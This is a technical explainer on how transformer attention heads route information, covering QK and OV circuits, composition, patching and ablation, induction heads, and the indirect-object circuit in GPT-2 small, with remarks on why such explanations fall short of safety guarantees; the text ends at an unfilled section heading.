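# How attention heads route information, and why explaining them does not certify that a model is safe

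## How an attention head moves information between tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which attention heads move information from one place in a text to another. A full-sized language model has hundreds of heads. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes from its parameters and internal activity, can describe some of these heads in more detail than almost anything else in a language model. Researchers often give safety as the reason for this work. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Anthropic paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped that reverse-engineering models would help explain present safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Judging whether an explanation of one head can support a guarantee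 about what the whole model will not do requires some knowledge of what these explanations contain.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 or more. For each token in its input, the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, this vector has 768 entries. At first the vector encodes the token's identity and its position in the text. The model then applies its layers in order (GPT-2 small has twelve), and each layer adds its output to the vector. Finally, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next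 token.

Each layer of a transformer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately and adds the result back to that vector. Only the heads move information between tokens, so a model with MLPs but no heads would have to predict the next token from the current one alone.

In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ updates the stream $h$ as follows:

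$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the layer's heads have added their part. Unrolled over all layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus a plain sum of everything that every head and every MLP wrote. This additivity is what makes the architecture tractable. A researcher can take one head's contribution out of the sum and ask how far it raised or lowered a particular logit. (Real models also rescale the stream before each component reads it, so this accounting holds for a given input only once its scale factors are fixed.) The stream does no processing of its own, and anything a component writes there persists until a later component writes something that cancels it.

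### The formula

A head has four matrices of trained parameters, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$, the current token. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for it, and for every token $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. In GPT-2 small these are vectors of 64 numbers. Then:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

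The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. The middle step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and a head "attends" to a token in proportion to the token's weight. The last step uses the weights to average the values, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the full width of the stream, where the head adds it to the current token's vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, included the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ (here, the square root of 64) on the suspicion that long vectors produce large dot products, which push softmax into a region where training barely changes anything.

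Suppose three tokens get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the tokens' values are the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is about (0.76, 0.33), which is mostly the first token's value. If the first score were 5 instead of 2, its weight would be about 0.98, and the head would nearly copy the first token's value.

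Attention weights must sum to one, and no finite score makes a weight exactly zero, so a head always attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues noticed that when no token is relevant to a head, it often puts its weight on a resting token whose value vector is small. The attention pattern then shows a large weight even though the head moves almost no information, so they prefer to plot each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector.

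### Where a head looks and what it copies

The score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, up to scaling. The query and key matrices affect it only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, which determines how much the head attends to each token. Token $j$ contributes $A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$ to the output, and the product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what information the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

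Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating where a head attends separately from what information it moves. If you run a model made only of attention layers, record every head's attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because all the model's nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns.

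The split visibly affects how small models behave. In a one-layer model, a head that attends from "in" back to "keep" can raise the logit of "mind", and the same head attending from "at" back to "keep" can raise the logit of "bay". But the OV circuit receives only the vector of "keep", with no information about whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "in" and of "mind" after "at". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this type by reading the matrices, which is decent evidence that the decomposition describes how these models compute.

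Both circuits also have low rank. In GPT-2 small, each is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64, so a head can read from at most 64 independent directions of the stream and write to at most 64. Two heads can therefore share the stream without interfering. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that heads weakly tend to read from distinct subspaces and write to somewhat less distinct ones, perhaps because several heads together can pick up more than a single head could.

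Elhage and colleagues say that no algorithmic mystery remains in a one-layer model without MLPs, but they compare their understanding to that of someone who understands a large database because they know how to query it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single expanded OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Their models also had no MLPs, which hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

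### How heads in different layers combine

Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's output. A head in a later layer can, because its input is a stream that already contains what earlier heads wrote. This is composition, and it takes three forms according to which matrix of the later head picks up the earlier head's output:

- Query composition: the output enters through $W_Q$ and changes what the later head searches for.
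- Key composition: the output enters through $W_K$ and changes which tokens match the search.
- Value composition: the output enters through $W_V$ and changes what the later head moves. The pair then acts like one "virtual" head with a pattern and an OV circuit of its own.

GPT-2 small completes the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the natural next word. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies how the attention heads involved pass signals to each other. At the second "John", a head in an early layer writes a signal that the name is a repeat. At the final "to", a head in a middle layer attends to that "John" and copies the signal over, which is value composition. The middle head's output then enters the query of a later head that copies a name into the answer. This is query composition, and it lowers the weight the later head gives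 to "John", so that head copies "Mary". Key composition is the basis of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

Heads can also cooperate without composing. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the John-and-Mary task with six names and a fixed template. A model with one head split its prediction about evenly between the two names, while a model with two heads in the same layer got every case right. Roughly, the first head added both names to the residual stream and the second added the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name mostly cancelled. GPT-2 small solves its version of the task with a longer chain of heads, so we can't tell which mechanism a model uses just from knowing that it performs the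 task.

Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for measuring composition between two heads from the parameters, without running the model. The score is the size of the product of the matrix through which one head writes and the matrix through which the other reads, divided by the sizes of the two matrices. Their original diagram of these scores was wrong because of a software bug, and the corrected one showed more composition. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found the unmodified score too noisy to use, since pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting each head's matrix into 64 one-dimensional pieces helped a great deal. One piece of one middle-layer head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces, and deleting the top-scoring piece of such a head usually cut the copying head's preference for "Mary" over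 "John" by 7 to 14 percent.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed the same score for every eligible pair of components in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of head pairs are aligned for key composition significantly more than chance would produce, and 34 percent significantly less. For value composition, 25 percent are significantly above chance and 65 percent significantly below. Because so many pairs score above chance, such a score is weak evidence about any one pair, which may partly explain why Merullo and colleagues saw noise. Wang's map shows only which channels the parameters permit, and finding out which of them carry information on a given input requires running the model.

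### Ablation, patching and features

It is easy to invent a plausible explanation of what a head does, so researchers test explanations by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove a component's output and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version replaces the output with zeros, but zero is not a neutral value for the rest of the network and can put it into a state that did not occur in training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts disrupts the network less. Wang used this averaging method on thirty heads of GPT-2 small that the map, built from parameters alone, had grouped together. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the measure was how much better the model predicted the second block than the first. Ablating the thirty heads destroyed 94.7 percent of that advantage, compared with a median of 1.9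 percent for random sets of the same size. The five heads that earlier methods identify as responsible for this kind of copying accounted for only 60.8 percent. Each of the others had little effect on its own, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time would probably have dismissed them.

Activation patching is more targeted than deleting a component's output. It replaces that output with the one the same component produced on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". If it does, that component handles something that differs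 between the two prompts. The method does not detect components that handle only what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a place.

The direction of the swap matters too. Patching from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring either one alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If A and B are backups for each other, restoring either one is enough and corrupting only one has no effect, so someone who ran only the necessity test would conclude that neither matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect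 carries over to examples not used in finding the circuit. Even then, the result depends on the setup. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any such experiment, including which value to swap in and which token positions to change, and argues that existing evaluations are sensitive to each of them.

Ablation and patching can show that a head's output matters, but not what it means. To learn what it means, researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that stand for something recognisable. Individual entries of an activation vector are usually hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so features share dimensions. The usual tool for separating features is a sparse autoencoder, a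 small network that learns a large dictionary of directions $D$ and approximates each activation $h$ as $h \approx Dz$, where nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. Researchers name a direction by inspecting the texts on which it is active, then test the name by strengthening or suppressing the direction and checking that the output changes to match. Because the dictionary only approximates each activation, whatever it misses goes unexamined. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

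### What a component does, and what the model never does

These tools show how much a particular measurement changes when a component's activity is replaced in a particular way on particular prompts. Enough of these results can establish what a component does, at least for inputs like those tested. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompts used.

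Someone deciding whether to deploy a model usually wants to know what it can be relied on never to do. For example, an operator might want to know that it will never reveal a password placed in its instructions, whatever a user types. That claim covers every possible input, nearly all of which will never be run, and every route through the network, including any that nobody has traced. Behavioural tests alone cannot establish it, because they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, but they also find "a clear gap between mechanistic explanation and reliable control or safety guarantees".

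The account of John and Mary answers the first question for one kind of sentence. Answering the second would mean proving, for example, that the same model never completes such a sentence with the wrong name. That proof would have to bound what all 144 heads and twelve MLPs could add to the residual stream on every sentence of that kind, including unusual ones.

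## Induction heads: the mechanism and the evidence

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, the head raises the logit of B when the model reads A again. For example, the opening of *Harry Potter* repeats the name "Dursleys", which language models typically split into several tokens, such as "D", "urs" and "leys". Once the name has appeared, a model with induction heads gives "leys" a much higher probability after the next "urs".

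The induction-head circuit is small enough to trace weight by weight, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads might account for most of what large language models learn from the text in their context. Later work has narrowed that claim considerably.

### How two heads complete the pattern

A head can't do this alone. Its score for an earlier token depends only on the residual streams at that token and at the current one. When the model reads the second A, the head should attend to B, but B's starting vector contains nothing about which token came before it. A head in an earlier layer has to put that information there, so standard one-layer models have no induction heads.

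On the text "A B ... A", the circuit works as follows:

1. At B, a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer attends one position back, to A. Its QK circuit fixes this position. Its OV circuit copies A's identity into B's residual stream, in a subspace separate from the one that holds B's own identity. B's stream now records that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's $W_Q$ turns A's identity into a query. Its $W_K$ reads the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at B also encodes A. Query and key match, and B gets a high attention score.
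3. The induction head's $W_V$ reads B's own identity, and its $W_O$ adds it to the stream at the second A, in a direction that raises B's logit.

Write $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ for the OV circuit of the previous-token head, assume that it attends only to the preceding token, and leave out whatever other components have written. The stream at B is then $x_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} x_A$, and the induction head's score for B is, up to scaling,

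$$x_A^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_B \;+\; x_A^\top \left( W_Q^\top W_K W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \right) x_A .$$

The first term compares A with B itself and contributes little. The second is the key composition between the two heads. For induction, the matrix in brackets has to give large values when the same token is on both sides and small values when the tokens differ. A rough test is to expand the matrix over the vocabulary and check whether its eigenvalues are mostly positive, since such a matrix tends to map a token to something like itself. The expanded OV circuit of a copying head should pass the same test. In the small attention-only models whose parameters the Anthropic group had examined, every induction head passed both tests.

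This procedure does not depend on what A and B are. The head does not store a table of word pairs, so it also works on sequences of random tokens unlike any training text.

The same behaviour can come from different weights. In GPT-2, which adds each token's position to the residual stream, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, and the head attends to the token there. This mechanism uses query composition and needs no previous-token head.

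Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete the simple account is in two-layer attention-only models and described the results in a comment published with the Olsson paper. Scherlis replaced each head's real attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much this recovered of the performance lost when the head was ablated. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, attending to exact matches of A B ... A (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent. Even in a model this small, the textbook description of an induction head leaves out about a third of what its attention contributes.

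### The induction score, and what "in-context learning" means here

Parameters become much harder to read once a model has MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour. They give the model a sequence of random tokens, then the same sequence again. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that a head can't meet these criteria by using common word pairings.

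The usual induction score captures the attention half of this definition. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compute it on a block of $n = 50$ random tokens followed by an exact copy. In terms of the attention pattern $A$, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=n+1}^{2n} A_{t,\,t-n+1}.$$

The token at position $t$ in the copy first occurred at position $t-n$, so position $t-n+1$ holds the token that followed it. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is averaged over 1,000 random sequences. A high score shows where a head attends but not what it copies. In their models above 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These would count as induction heads if judged by an attention score alone.

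"In-context learning" has two meanings. Many researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model solves the next one. Olsson and colleagues use it more generally, for a model's tendency to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measure this by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In most of their trained models, loss is about 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower at the 500th token, so the correct token gets, as a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability there as at the 50th.

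### Six lines of evidence

The evidence that induction heads are the main source of this drop in loss comes from 34 models, ranging from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

In every model with more than one layer, the drop grows abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stays roughly constant. Induction heads form in the same period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text (somewhat earlier in the small models). The change is large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve. The models' predictions also change in ways that induction would produce. On the *Harry Potter* passage, models get better at predicting "leys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

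Timing alone can mislead. Models might learn at that moment to compose layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they also point out that they saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. To get beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token:

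$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1},$$

with $\sigma(\alpha)$ a trainable number between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job for free. One-layer models, which otherwise never show the jump, now did, and two-layer models showed it earlier. That is good evidence that induction is the minimum needed for the jump, though larger models could still have other mechanisms on top.

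Ablation is the most direct test. In small attention-only models, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. Small models with MLPs gave a similar result, but it was harder to interpret because removing a head also affects the MLPs that use its output. The full-scale models were not ablated, partly because the compute required grows faster than model size.

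For large models the argument therefore relies on weaker evidence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy random sequences also do more abstract things. One attends across English, French and German versions of a sentence to the word that should come next. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads run a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, matching tokens that are similar instead of identical. They also argue that any mechanism that finds earlier cases and copies their outcome must improve prediction as the text grows. Finally, they argue from continuity, since large models look like small ones on every measurement the researchers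 could make.

Their own grading of the combined evidence is more cautious than the way others have often cited it:

| Induction heads account for | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| most in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

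### Why several heads form, and why suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the sudden change in a setting where they could intervene throughout training. They trained a two-layer attention-only model on short sequences of labelled images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed one character and its label, a second character and its label, then one of the two characters again, and the model had to give the matching label. Labels were random in each sequence, so memorising them didn't help. Accuracy first plateaued at 50 percent, while the model guessed between the two labels in the sequence, then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

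All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing any one of them barely affected accuracy, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered it to about 98 percent. Keeping only the strongest also gave about 98 percent. The seven weaker heads together therefore do the job about as well as the strongest does alone, which removing them one at a time does not reveal. The connections were redundant too, with three previous-token heads each able to supply several induction heads.

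The model doesn't need all these heads. When Singh and colleagues disabled all but one second-layer head from the start of training, the model still learned the task, though more slowly, whichever head they kept. They conclude that the extra heads speed up learning.

Researchers can use a method called clamping to find out what has to be in place before the jump. Throughout training, they force chosen activations to the values they would have if one part of the circuit already worked, and watch how the model learns the rest. The reasoning comes from a toy problem in which a model must learn three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, but the loss depends only on their products $a_i b_j c_k$. While all three are small, improving one hardly helps, and learning stalls. As they grow, each speeds up the learning of the others, and the loss drops suddenly. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at their final values, the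 model learns $a$ along a smooth curve. So if clamping part of a network leaves a smooth curve, the model probably has only one component left to learn. If a plateau and sudden drop remain, at least two parts are still interacting.

Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern did not remove the plateau. Supplying everything the first layer does made the drop much sharper, at about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, but the plateau remained. The curve became smooth when the model only had to learn to copy the label to the output, and nearly smooth when it only had to learn to match query to key. Singh and colleagues conclude that three components must work together: a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and copies it forward, a match between query and key in the induction head, and the copying of the answer to the output. Copying the answer to the output affected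 the timing, although earlier accounts had mostly treated it as easy. Adding more possible labels delayed this copying, while adding more kinds of character delayed the matching.

This explains how gradual learning can produce an abrupt change, at least in a two-layer model with an artificial task. The worry about timing remains for language models, where a previous-token head could become useful to several other circuits at once.

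### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested induction heads against a rival explanation of few-shot learning. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model has to work out that the task is to give antonyms. Earlier research had found heads whose outputs encode the task. The sum of those outputs is called a "function vector", and adding it to the residual stream on another prompt makes the model perform the task without any useful examples.

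To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task, replaced the head's output with the average, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. In twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared the top 2 percent of heads on this measure with the top 2 percent by induction score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five.

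The two scores were correlated, however. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Previous studies, one of them on a 66-billion-parameter model, had found that removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but they may have removed function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

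The pattern reversed on the Olsson measure, which is the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, this drop depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the two meanings of "in-context learning". However, in models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected this measure no more than removing random heads did, while Olsson and colleagues found large effects in their own small models. The experiments differ in which heads they removed and how, which may explain the discrepancy, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle this.

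The two kinds of head also seem to be related in how they develop during training. In the Pythia models, whose training snapshots are public, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads have high induction scores early on and lose them later, and no head showed the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt think induction may be a stepping stone to the more capable mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The evidence against this alternative is that removing function-vector heads with no significant induction score still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. But the stepping-stone account doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. A direct test would be to suppress induction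 heads during training, which clamping makes possible, and check whether function-vector heads still form.

### Copying words and copying meanings

The fuzzy heads can't translate token by token when a word has three tokens in one language and two in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy whole words.

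The test uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". It patches a head's output into a prompt from which the word is missing, at the position just before the word would begin, and measures the probability of the word's second token, "ax". A head that copies one token at a time should help predict "w", but one that also helps predict "ax" is probably carrying the whole word. Heads that scored high, called concept induction heads, were largely separate from the token induction heads that copy random tokens. Token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads tend to attend to the end of the next word, where models usually gather a word's meaning.

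Removing concept heads and removing token heads impaired different abilities. Llama-2-7B got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms without concept heads, but could still copy nonsense. When it lost token heads instead, it could still translate but failed at copying nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal. When Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads and asked for a verbatim copy of a sentence, the model produced a paraphrase. Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop to copy, wrote a one-line expression for the same task. The separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9B, and weaker for single-token words.

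Concept heads seem to carry meanings in a form that doesn't depend on language. Patching their outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt made Llama-2-7B write the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the concept the same. The roles partly overlap, since in both Llama models the strongest concept head is also the strongest function-vector head.

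Removing a mechanism that researchers understand may therefore not be enough to control a model. If an operator disabled a model's token induction heads to stop it from repeating confidential instructions, the model might no longer repeat them word for word, but it could presumably still reveal their content in other words.

### Finding induction heads from the weights

Every score so far requires running the model on chosen inputs. A measure computed from parameters alone would avoid that. For small attention-only models the eigenvalue test already does this. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes one for larger models that use rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle depending on their positions. With $R(\Delta)$ as the rotation for two tokens $\Delta$ positions apart, the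 measure is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top \left(R(\Delta) - I\right) W_K \rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert^2},$$

averaged over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the context. It compares how much the QK circuit changes with distance to its size with no rotation. An induction head has to match content wherever it occurs, so its $\rho$ should be low.

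Heads with lower $\rho$ tended to have higher induction scores in all four models tested. The rank correlation was −0.74 in the model with 135 million parameters, −0.71 at 1.1 billion, −0.55 at 1.7 billion and −0.59 at 7 billion. But $\rho$ is still a crude detector. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ten strongest induction heads were spread through the lowest 30 percent of heads by $\rho$, which leaves 300 candidates for every thousand heads. Bento calls a low $\rho$ necessary but not sufficient for induction, though the claim that it is necessary rests on a pattern in four models rather than a proof.

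Bento does prove the narrower claim that if $\rho$ is exactly zero, the head's attention scores do not depend on the distance between two tokens, for any input, across the distances in $\mathcal{D}$. Unlike an ablation result, this needs no test prompts. But it covers only the scores of one head, given the residual streams it reads, and not the model's output. Real induction heads also have a low but nonzero $\rho$.

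### What holds at which model sizes

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives some of the widest evidence that small groups of induction heads matter causally. Xu used activations to find the heads, then compared the effect of removing them with that of removing random heads from the same layers. In a 124-million-parameter model, removing six heads (three of which were previous-token heads) cut accuracy at completing A B ... A among random tokens from 16.1 percent to 0.85 percent, while removing the random set cut it to 10.6 percent. Xu reports that a circuit of three to six heads is necessary in every model tested, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, with 1 billion active on any token. In the three largest models, however, accuracy was only 1 to 5 percent before any heads were removed, so the heads are necessary for completions that those models rarely get right on this test.

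Xu also trained one 51-million-parameter design six times from different random starting points. The training text mixed stories with a task that required recalling a "secret code" from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but each relied on a different set of heads. One relied on four heads in the first layer, while in the other five the method picked out heads in the last three layers. A map of the heads in one model may therefore be wrong for a retrained copy.

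The weight-by-weight account of induction heads is secure for attention-only models of a few layers, where these heads also produce most of the fall in loss over the course of a text. Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave the same way on random sequences in every multi-layer model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt add causal evidence, which the 2022 work lacked, that induction heads contribute to the fall in loss in models of 345 million to 7 billion parameters. We don't know whether they contribute most of it in models of that size, and above a billion parameters they probably do not drive few-shot learning. Much of the original argument relied on the fuzzy heads of large models. Researchers have evidence about what those heads attend to and what breaks without them, but no account of their weights comparable to the one for A B ... A.

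## What other attention heads do, and what decides where a head looks

Induction heads continue earlier patterns, but in many texts the right next word doesn't follow the pattern. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an induction head would predict "the", because "the" followed the earlier "to", but GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this prediction through 26 attention heads of seven types. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt to explain, end to end, something a language model does with natural text.

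### How GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary"

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which means the correct name was typically about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

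In the main route, described earlier, duplicate-token heads signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. Inhibition heads move that signal to the final "to", where it steers a copying head, called a name mover, towards "Mary". These terms for the heads come from Wang and colleagues.

They found these roles in reverse order, starting from the output. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once, so it can't separate a head that writes the answer from one that only influences other heads. They therefore developed path patching, which tests one connection at a time. The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence and on a copy with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated. In a third run, on the original sentence, the experimenter replaces one head's output with its output from the copy, freezes every other head at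 its original output, and records what arrives at a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's query. The final run changes only that receiver's input to the recorded value, and the drop in the logit difference shows how much the connection matters.

Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, called name movers, stood out as raising the difference when the logits were the receiver. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and converted the result to logits. The input name was among the top five more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less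 confident, which reduces the penalty when it is wrong.

Name movers would copy any name, so something has to direct them to "Mary". The researchers used path patching into the name movers' queries and found four heads, called inhibition heads, in the eighth and ninth layers. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads themselves put about half their attention on the second "John".

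They could be passing on the name to avoid or the place to avoid. To find out, the researchers patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the first two names had swapped places, or different names stood in the same places, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted, and $T$ is 1 if the signal about the name is the original, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is inverted. Position matters more than twice as much. Inverting it alone made the model prefer "John", while inverting the name signal alone did not. The position is probably relative, since a longer opening before the sentence changed nothing. In effect, the inhibition heads mostly pass on a pointer to the earlier "John".

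Path patching into the inhibition heads' values then led back to four heads active at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and two induction heads attend to "went", the token after it. Further patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" found two previous-token heads, as in the usual induction circuit. Both induction heads also attended and copied as expected on repeated random tokens. In this circuit, however, they help locate the earlier "John" instead of predicting "went" as they usually would. Patching in altered positions for these four heads reproduced at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but not its position reproduced less than 8 percent.

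If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model wrongly preferred "John" 23 percent of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent. This successful prediction supports the account, though the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without it.

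The account has gaps too. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head's output comes to carry a position, or why the inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They mostly did not study the MLPs, although removing every MLP after the first layer destroyed the behaviour. Removing the name movers did surprisingly little damage, because backup heads took over.

### Retrieval heads and attention sinks

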